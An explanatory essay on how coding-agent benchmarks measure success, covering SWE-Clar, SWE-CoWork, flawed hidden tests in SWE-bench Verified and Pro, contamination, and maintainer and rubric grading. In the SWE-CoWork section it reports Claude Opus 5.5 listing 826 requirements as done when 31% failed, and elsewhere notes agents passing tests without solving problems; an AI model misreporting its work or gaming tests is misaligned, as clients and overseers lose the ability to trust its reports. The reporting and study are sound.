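With only 100 tasks, the order at the top is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 58% to 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 53% to 72% for Claude Opus 5. Astra also helped write the requirements, questions and tests, which may have given it an advantage.

Li and colleagues then varied how much information the agent had. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks with no client contact, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions. With no contact, Luna still met 37.5% of the individual requirements, using only the request, the files and its own guesses. It passed far fewer tasks than that because each task has about five requirements, and a single wrong guess fails the task.

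The agents got only part of the missing information from the client because they stopped asking questions too early. They could ask unlimited questions, but when they chose to stop, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. (These figures exclude conversations of unusual length.) The understanding scores are higher partly because agents worked out some requirements from the files and partly because incomplete answers earned half marks.

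After a full explanation, models usually answered correctly, but their code was sometimes still wrong. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, a model described the right behaviour and then wrote software that failed the tests for it. In one task, Luna correctly answered that the program should report an error for malformed historical data but return an empty result for an empty history. However, its code converted the input to a list before checking it, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty list, so the program reported no error.

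### A simulated software company

In many organisations no single client knows all the requirements. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs. Each of the 101 assignments uses a different real codebase. The agent starts with a brief handover note, finds the remaining requirements in workplace records or by asking colleagues, reconciles any conflicting information, and changes the code. Hidden tests then check the result.

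In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the reference solutions to the assignments add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files. The agent has eight hours and a handover note of a little over 200 words. The crucial requirements are spread over an average of six colleagues, all played by a language model.

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for new behaviour and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8%. But an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments and Opus 5.5 completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, sent almost no messages to colleagues and obtained under 2% of the requirements they held.

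Xuan also gave two of the models the complete requirements at the start. Their pass rates on the tests rose by about 16 percentage points, which took Astra to nearly 79%. The number of completed assignments did not change.

An analysis of Opus 5.5 found problems at several stages. On average, it sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that colleagues sometimes put off answering, and Opus 5.5 never followed up in 153 of 450 such cases. In its final reports, it listed 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. A client who cannot read code would have little way of telling which ones had failed.

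### Missing information or poor execution

In SWE-Clar, complete requirements let Luna pass 26 more tasks out of 100. In SWE-CoWork, they did not increase the number of completed assignments. Taken at face value, the first result suggests that a missing goal causes much of the failure, and the second suggests that it causes almost none.

The two benchmarks agree much better on individual checks. A check is one requirement in SWE-Clar and one test of new behaviour in SWE-CoWork. The table gives the pass rates with and without complete requirements, and the share of failures that disappeared when the agent had complete requirements.

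| | GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-Clar | GLM-5.3 Flash, SWE-Clar | GPT-6 Astra, SWE-CoWork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed after asking | 82.7% | 77.8% | 62.9% |
| Checks passed with complete requirements | 93.2% | 91.1% | about 79% |
| Share of failed checks removed | 61% | 60% | about 43% |
| Whole tasks passed after asking | 49% | 39% | 8% |
| Whole tasks passed with complete requirements | 75% | 71% | 8% |
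| Share of failed tasks removed | 51% | 52% | none |

By this measure, missing information accounts for between two fifths and three fifths of the failed checks, and execution accounts for the rest. The analysis of Opus 5.5 gives a similar result using a different method. Cornelißen reports that, of the failed tests Xuan's team could trace to a requirement, 56% failed in the implementation even though the agent had already obtained the requirement.

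Whole tasks behave differently because missing one requirement fails the task. If a task has k requirements and the agent meets each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^k. With five requirements, raising p from 0.827 to 0.932 raises the completion rate from 39% to 70%, close to what Luna achieved. With 20 requirements, raising p from 0.63 to 0.79 raises the completion rate from about 0.01% to 0.9%, a difference too small to notice in a sample of 101. Real failures are not independent and tend to cluster in the hardest assignments, which is presumably why Astra completed 8% rather than almost none. But the arithmetic shows how better information can improve most of the work without changing the number of finished assignments.

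The unchanged count is also only weak evidence that information has no effect on completion. With 8 successes in 101 assignments, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of two or three assignments.

Simulated colleagues and all-or-nothing scoring don't always produce such low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested agents on 56 simulated workdays of organisational work, with 15 colleagues and events that kept changing the priorities. A workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of them, though 13 of the 18 models solved under 20%. The work isn't comparable to changing 60 files of code, and neither SWE-Clar nor SWE-CoWork tested Fable 5.2. Still, the result makes it less likely that coordinating with colleagues keeps the best agents from finishing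 in SWE-CoWork. The size of the assignments seems a better explanation.

A client may care more about how many requirements are met than about how many deliveries are perfect. If a booking site has one wrong refund rule, that is a nuisance, but the owner can send it back to be fixed. In SWE-Clar, the agent delivers only once and can't fix its work after the tests are run.

### When agents ask

Li and colleagues instructed their agents to look for missing details and ask about them. In HiL-Bench, the agents had a tool for asking questions but had to judge for themselves when a gap was serious enough to use it, and they judged badly. With all the information, the four models tested solved between 67% and 85% of the software tasks at least once in three attempts, but only between 1% and 9% when they had to ask for what was missing.

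The study's design partly explains that collapse. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking questions, and an agent needs the answer to every gap to pass. Ordinary requests are less strict. The models also date from early 2026. The share of gaps that agents asked about is more informative, and it was also low, at 24% to 36% on the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much general engineering practice that they fill a gap with a common pattern without noticing that something is missing. An agent that reads "a day ahead" and writes a 24-hour rule without comment would be doing the same.

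Asking about everything is no solution, since the owner would soon stop answering. HiL-Bench therefore scores questions with a formula that penalises both silence and spam. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, recall is the share of gaps that it resolves, and the score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, has a recall of 0.8 but scores only 0.145. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward for relevant questions and a penalty for irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from database tasks to software tasks and vice versa.

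Ambig-SWE, another benchmark, removes information from software bug reports and lets the agent question a simulation of the person who reported the bug. According to Li and colleagues, the scoring covers both how much information the agent recovers and whether its repair passes the tests. An agent that guesses the missing information correctly can therefore score well on the repair but poorly on recovering information.

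Li and colleagues found that two models did worse when they could keep asking questions while coding, even though many gaps become visible only during the work. Luna passed 49% of the tasks when it asked all its questions first and 26% when it could alternate between asking and coding. GLM-5.3 Flash's pass rate fell from 39% to 13%. Both models also understood the requirements less well at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with newer answers, but they did not test this explanation directly.

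This is compatible with the HiL-Bench result, because SWE-Clar agents can read all the supplied files before they finish asking, and can look for gaps before they have written any code that a later answer would overturn. Luna and Flash also passed the fewest tasks in the main comparison (Luna tied with Kimi K3), and stronger models may cope better with answers that arrive halfway through. Dividing the work does not seem to help by itself. When Titov had agents solve 700 existing benchmark tasks in several steps, the cost roughly doubled and the success rate showed no stable change.

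### Clients who have not decided

SWE-Clar and SWE-CoWork both rely on a complete specification that exists before the agent starts but is hidden from it. A real client may not have one. When a client had changed a requirement during the original Upwork job, Li and colleagues used the final confirmed version, so the simulated client can state on the first day what the real client may have worked out only after weeks of discussion. Luna's 75% with complete requirements depends on a document that some of those clients could not have written at the start.

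SWE-DIVE comes closer to simulating a client who is still making up their mind. Brehme and colleagues have a language model play one of three roles taken from recorded sessions. The Expert Nitpicker keeps the goal fixed and sends precise corrections, the Vague Requester gives broad instructions and leaves the details to the agent, and the Mind Changer reverses the goal partway through. In a worked example with an older Google model, the agent fixed a one-line bug for all three, but for the Vague Requester it also rewrote a good deal of other code and broke ten tests that had passed before.

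In a pilot on 11 tasks, the agent's success rates were similar across the three roles, but it solved too few tasks for the comparison to mean much. In the worked example, the Mind Changer changed only the preferred method. The agent still had to fix the original bug, and the original tests still determined success, so even this conversation had a fixed goal behind it.

When a client changes their mind, the agent also has to keep track of which earlier requirements still apply. If the owner first specifies that customers who fail to turn up get nothing, and later extends the deadline for cancelling, the agent has to replace the old deadline and keep the rule about no-shows. *Take It From Here* (2026) tests this with agents that take over an existing project and its message history. None of the six configurations tested produced a fully correct list of the current requirements, and some updates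 dropped older constraints that still applied. Across 37 targets, agents delivered everything required about 5% of the time on average in one test condition and 8% in another.

Some choices stay open no matter how well the agent asks about them. If it asks whether illness excuses a late cancellation, the owner may reply that it depends on the customer. The agent could then build a program that lets the owner approve refunds one at a time. This would take the owner a few minutes a week, but it wouldn't force them to invent a rule they would soon regret. The program would fail hidden tests that require an automatic refund, even if it was the version the owner liked best.

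## How hidden tests stand in for the goal

SWE-Clar's hidden tests came from a complete list of requirements that researchers had reconstructed for each job. The best-known coding benchmarks take their tests from the history of open-source projects, which is less work. An agent gets a real problem that a programmer once fixed, and its solution is graded with the tests the programmer added to check that fix.

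### From an old bug to a graded task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept a pull request if the project had merged it, if it resolved an issue (a problem report or feature request), and if it changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept only cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. After they dropped cases that would not install or run, 2,294 tasks remained.

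The agent gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It doesn't get the human fix or the tests. It produces a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the patch passes if it meets two conditions:

1. The tests that failed before the human fix now succeed.
2. The tests that succeeded both before and after the human fix still succeed.

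Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that the patch broke nothing else. About 60% of the tasks have only one test of the first kind, while the median task has 51 of the second. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Tests used to grade patches are a lot like the rules of chess. They give each patch a result, run without human help, stay the same during the work, and give the same result no matter who asks. The goal they stand in for may have none of these properties.

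The programmer who wrote the tests had a particular fix in mind. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that a test which fails before the fix and passes after it can distinguish those two versions of the program. It may still reject a third version that solves the problem differently, or accept one that solves only part of it. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code, and some changed a different part of the program.

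OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores its "copy" option. The hidden test requires the program to show a warning that the option will be removed, in the exact words the project's developers chose while discussing their pull request. The agent can't see that discussion, so it could fail the test even if it makes the option work, which is a sensible response to the issue.

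Hidden tests sometimes check a tiny detail that the task description doesn't state. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes an issue asking that a date-selection form stop crashing when it receives a very large year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns whatever the user submitted, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

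Tests can also be too lenient. A test may cover only the example in the issue, or run a changed line of code without checking what it produces. A maintainer might also refuse to merge a patch that passes every test.

### Two errors in one score

Let s be the share of tasks on which the agent's patch does what the issue asks. Let f be the false-fail rate, the share of these correct patches that the tests reject, and g the false-pass rate, the share of wrong patches that they accept. Then

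observed pass rate = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

VentureBeat reported estimates of both error rates for SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with similar tests. The company Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones.

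Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks. The tests accept 76% of its 70 correct patches (53.2) and 8.5% of its 30 wrong ones (2.55). The agent's score is therefore 55.8%, about 14 points too low.

With these error rates, a real difference of 10 points between two agents shows up as 6.75 points, because the formula multiplies s by 1 − f − g. The errors cancel for an agent that truly solves about 26% of the tasks, but weaker agents score too high and stronger agents score too low. A benchmark can therefore look accurate when it is new and become misleading as agents improve.

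A perfect agent would score only 76% at these rates. But one model has scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so the rates can't be the same for every agent. A sample of 30 tasks is small, and f also depends on how often an agent's fixes resemble the original ones. Of two agents that solve problems equally well, the one that more often chooses the same function names as the human developers will score higher.

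Fishtest also produces false passes and false fails, but these errors come from chance, so playing more games makes them rarer. Rerunning a coding benchmark doesn't help in the same way, because a test that requires the exact wording of a warning that the task description never mentions will reject the same good patch every time.

### Filtering out unfair tasks

In August 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks by hand. Working with the SWE-bench team, it had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue's description of the problem was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or a 3 from even one reviewer.

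The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In total, OpenAI filtered out 68.3% and chose 500 of the remaining tasks for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original. The new benchmark had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks.

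Many faults still got through. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, from different companies, compare each task's description with its tests. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models judged that some reasonable fix would fail the tests. The models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified, or 23%. On tasks where earlier evidence had settled whether the task was overspecified, the pair caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Nobody has measured how accurate they are on borderline cases.

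Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Looser tests let more patches through even when the original tests were fair, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed, mostly on five tasks. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 agents on the public leaderboard would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

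Other researchers looked for wrong patches that had passed the tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on *SWE-bench Verified* in which an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote extra tests for code that the original tests did not reach. They also generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from the top 30 agents. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes a more aggressive search, in which an AI auditor wrote new tests to distinguish each passing patch from the human fix and overturned 26.8% of the passing patches.

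These higher figures probably include some valid patches. The auditor in SWE-Proof counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the human fix passed, but two good fixes may handle an unusual input differently when the issue doesn't specify what should happen. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend checking the requirement when such a difference appears, and allowing "uncertain" as an answer.

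Even so, the false-pass rate for a strong agent could be much higher than the 8.5% in Datacurve's sample. In Yu and colleagues' study, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under stronger tests. If those tests were right, 16.6% of its patches were wrong but had passed the original tests. At most another 21.2% were wrong and had failed them, so at least 44% of its wrong patches had passed. A strong agent's mistakes may be harder to catch because its patches usually handle the obvious cases.

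The two corrections shift the top scores in opposite directions by roughly similar amounts, so a total score can be nearly right even when many individual tasks are graded wrongly. The ranking of the agents is less reliable. The top agent fell to fifth place under the stronger tests, and 28 of the 30 agents changed rank under the looser ones.

### Answers seen in training

Progress on Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That rate applies only to these difficult tasks, but 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent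 that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which isn't named in the issue, so a working solution without a function of that name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description left out. For example, one human-written pull request fixed three problems in a mathematics library. The task based on it described only one, but the tests covered all three.

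Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the project had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. Its training data had contained information about the later version.

This is contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the tasks or their answers. To look for more of it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce specific details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one task's description and human fix from only its ID number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

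OpenAI had warned of contamination when it launched Verified. Because the tasks all came from public GitHub projects, it said, models trained on internet text had probably seen them. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found little difference between most models' results on older and newer tasks, but those models solved so few tasks that the comparison could easily have missed an effect of contamination.

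A contaminated model can score higher in two ways. It may have memorized the solution, which raises s on these tasks without making the model any better at new ones. Or it may solve the problem itself but recall the name or message the original developers chose, which lowers f. An unfair test therefore gives an advantage to models that have seen the answer. OpenAI found evidence of this advantage but did not estimate how many points it added to any model's score. It stopped reporting results on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

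### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* with both problems in mind. It has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. To reduce contamination, they took the public tasks from projects whose licences might discourage AI companies from training on their code, and bought code from startups for another 276. They keep the remaining 858 private to check later whether models have become good at the public tasks in particular. The tasks are also larger. The average human fix changes 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines in one or two files in the original SWE-bench.

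To reduce false fails, people added a list of requirements to each description, based partly on what the tests check. If a test checks for an exact error message, the requirements include that message. Where necessary, they also list the function names that the tests use. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the fall to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions.

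This approach makes the grading fairer by telling the agent which solution to build, but the tests are as narrow as before. It also makes the tasks less like a client's request, because the shop owner can't derive requirements from tests that nobody has written yet. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a real task may have many correct solutions that fail the original tests, and that an ideal grader would accept any of them.

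OpenAI's February post described contamination in Pro as rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete human fix. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

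In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project's code, which helped them tell whether nearby code filled a gap in the task's description. A researcher then read their summaries and decided whether the task was broken. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken.

In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the human fix before looking at the AI analysis, and referred disagreements for further review. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. The faults fell into four main categories.

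| Fault | What is wrong | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require an implementation detail that the description doesn't mention | False fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests require behaviour that the description omits and the agent couldn't reasonably infer | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False pass |
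| Misleading prompt | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False fail |

The largest disagreement was over low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with about 30 (4.1%) for the pipeline. Both counts may be too low overall, because nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that passed the first filter. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 258 public tasks for overspecified tests alone. But the researchers had no Pro tasks they knew to be sound, so they could not measure how often the judges wrongly flagged sound tasks on this benchmark.

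OpenAI blamed the way projects produce this material. Issues and pull requests are part of a long conversation between people, and the tests in a pull request check one particular change. Five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, the company withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically to test models.

### Passing a broken task

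According to OpenAI, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 passes. The pipeline judged 200 of the tasks broken, leaving 531. Even if the top-scoring model passed all 531, at least 56 of its passes must have been on broken tasks. The engineers found only 482 tasks sound, which raises that minimum to 105.

Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, because an incomplete patch can pass them. But the pipeline put only about 30 tasks in that category, so at least 26 of the 56 passes must have come on tasks with a different main fault, usually one that makes a correct patch more likely to fail.

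An agent can still solve a task whose test is unfairly strict. Such a test accepts only one of several good solutions, but the agent may happen to choose that one. Aggarwal and Hu say the agent can guess the unstated detail, infer it from the rest of the code, or remember it from training. Guessing often works when the human developers made a common choice. On Verified, the top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the tasks flagged as overspecified and 88% of the others. Agents also sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem, and the auditors may have been wrong about some tasks.

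Faulty tasks alone can't explain the rise in scores. The starting figure of 23.3% exaggerates the rise, because it matches a result that Deng and colleagues got for GPT-5 with a spending limit of $2 per task. In their main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6%, or about 319 tasks. But going from 319 to 587 is still a gain of 268 tasks, more than either count of broken tasks. At least 68 of the additional passes were on tasks that the pipeline had not judged broken, or at least 19 by the engineers' stricter count. Some of those passes could still come from contamination.

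### Finding faults and fixing them

OpenAI also concluded from its audit that stronger models make faults in a benchmark easier to find, because they can read every description, test and failed attempt more thoroughly than people have time to. The 2024 review needed 93 developers, whereas Aggarwal and Hu's method needs one call to each of two models per task. A version with only a one-paragraph prompt still caught 72% of the known overspecified tasks in their development set.

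This is a good answer to the complaint that audits are too expensive, but it doesn't settle what to do with a faulty task. Loosening the tests may let wrong patches pass. In one of Aggarwal and Hu's repairs, the looser test accepted any absolute file path containing "pylint", including incorrect ones. Adding tests may cause more valid solutions to be rejected. Adding the missing detail to the description, as Deng and colleagues did, makes the task less realistic.

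If the test for the shop's refund rule requires a 24-hour deadline but the owner wrote only "a day ahead", a model can easily notice the mismatch. The owner decides whether a midnight deadline should also pass. In an old open-source project, there is often nobody to ask, so the person repairing the test has to decide what the issue meant.

Writing new tasks avoids some of this. Epoch AI describes Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, as 113 new tasks with hand-written tests that check what the program does, not how it was built. In the comparison VentureBeat reported, these tests accepted 0.3% of wrong patches and rejected 1.1% of correct ones. Datacurve was comparing its own product with a competitor's, used only 30 tasks from each, and relied on a language model to decide which patches were correct. But the gap between the two benchmarks is so large that a somewhat biased judge seems unlikely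 to explain all of it. People who write a task and its tests together can make sure that the two match, which programmers had no reason to do when they were only fixing a bug.

### An audit trail for every score

Companies use these scores to choose software and to advertise it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team after seeing "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation, without learning that some of the tasks were unfair or that the model may have seen the answers. Jatin Ganhotra proposes a simple norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score should also report:

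- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the publisher did to prevent and detect contamination
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

AI companies already disclose some of this in footnotes. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it mentioned evidence of memorisation next to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and that Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4.7. But Ganhotra adds that OpenAI published its audit results without saying which tasks it had judged broken.

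Without labels showing which tasks are broken, a model's score on the sound ones is very uncertain. A model with 587 passes could have scored anywhere from 73% to 100% on the 531 sound tasks. The low figure assumes it passed all 200 broken tasks and 387 sound ones, and the high figure assumes it passed only 56 broken tasks and every sound one. Anyone with the list of broken tasks and the model's results on each task could work out the real figure in minutes.

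Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. That standard is harder to apply there, because secrecy also protects a benchmark from contamination. Publishing the tests' unstated requirements would give future models another chance to learn them. A company could still let an outside auditor examine the private tasks and publish the number of faults and the score on the sound tasks.

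## How reviewers' judgement becomes a score

A sound test can show that a program refunds the right customers, but not that anybody would want to keep the code. Maintainers also ask whether the next programmer will understand a change, whether it duplicates something the project already has, and whether it includes tests. These things may not affect what the program does today, so running it won't reveal them. Somebody has to read the code and judge it, and a benchmark has to combine many such judgements into a score.

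### Asking the maintainers

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compared tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then read 15 of its attempts, each at a different task, and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one did not implement the main function correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair these four, about a third of the 1.3 hours that a task had taken the original programmers.

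In March 2026, METR reported a larger study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, a documentation tool, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

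The maintainers reviewed the patches as ordinary pull requests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted each one or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because the agents' instructions did not require proper ones.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 32 of them (68%), whereas a chess arbiter rechecking 47 checkmates would confirm them all.

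METR treated 68% as the score of a good human programmer and divided by it:

adjusted score = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

For example, if the maintainers accept patches for 34% of the tasks, the adjusted score is 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and got a patch accepted on about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 34%.

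These figures are compatible with the earlier study, which found nothing fit to merge. They imply that maintainers accept about 40% of the patches that pass the tests. At that rate, four rejections in a row would happen 13% of the time.

Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer if maintainers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they also accept 5% of bad patches, the true share of good patches is about 28%, not 34%. The baseline may also reflect changed standards, since a maintainer may now reject code that met the project's standards when it was merged. If the maintainers recognised some of the human patches, the baseline is too high.

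The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of 47, and METR's confidence intervals do not account for this. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The estimate of the gap is therefore rough, but the true gap is unlikely to be zero.

METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. To check this, METR had the maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and they found the tests at fault on only one task. With so few tasks, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audits found many overly strict tests in the same benchmark, so the assumption may be slightly unfair to the agents.

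Maintainers' fussiness about the last details doesn't explain the gap either. METR asked them how close each patch was to being ready to merge, and they judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way there. By this easier standard, the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem.

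Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a pull request after review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. It is also unclear from the study whether the gap between maintainers' scores and test scores is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on the scikit-learn tasks maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores.

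Models have improved a great deal since Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Maintainers apply a different standard, so this result does not show how far the gap has closed.

### Writing the judgement down

Four people had to read 343 patches to score five models, and a sixth model would need new reviews. A rubric is a list of written criteria. Each criterion gets its own verdict, and the benchmark combines the verdicts into a score. A rubric saves most of the reviewing because maintainers decide once what they would accept, and the benchmark can apply their criteria to any number of patches.

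In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark built this way. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote the 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task.

Each criterion is either a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is something that would make the maintainer refuse the change, such as a wrong result or a serious slowdown. A non-blocker is a matter of quality that the maintainer would like but could live without. In simplified form, the score is

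score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ if the patch meets every blocker, and 0 otherwise

Here cᵢ is 1 if the patch meets criterion i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric has two blockers with a weight of 4 each and two non-blockers with a weight of 1 each. A patch that meets both blockers and one non-blocker scores 90%. A patch that misses only one blocker would score 60% in an ordinary weighted average, but under this rule it scores zero because a patch can't be partly merged.

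FrontierCode uses several methods to check the criteria.

| Question | Method | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Hidden tests | All the tests succeed |
| Does it work, when many designs are possible? | A model adapts the tests to the agent's design | The adapted tests succeed |
| Does the project still build and run? | The project's own commands | They finish without an error |
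| Did the agent write useful tests? | The agent's tests run on the old code | They fail |
| Did the agent change only what it had to? | Limits on files, size and sometimes location | The change stays within the limits |
| Is the code well written? | A model compares the change with a written criterion | The model's score reaches a threshold |

Running the agent's tests on the old code is a good way to judge them without reading them. If a test of the shop's refund rule passes on a version of the site that has no refund rule, it cannot be testing the rule. A test that always fails would also fail on the old code, so the check is only useful if the same test passes on the new code.

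The adapted tests address a fault in SWE-bench Verified, where a working patch could fail because it had no function named "get_annotation". A model changes the names in the test or the program so that they match, and the test then runs as usual. More good patches pass this way, but a model that changes too much could adapt the test so that a faulty patch passes.

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong solution. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. The task's author writes a correct solution that differs from the original, to check whether the rubric rejects it. Finally, the task's author writes four solutions of different quality, whose scores should range from 0 to 100%. Reviewers can send the task back at any stage.

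Lu and colleagues say that this produced 81% fewer errors, but in one place the figure refers to false passes compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another to all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks.

### Two patches that print the same warning

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent must write one function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems. It must then use this function for every warning.

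Some warnings are several lines long. The rubric requires all the lines to go through LOG_WARNING, as in this shortened version:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the others straight to standard error:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

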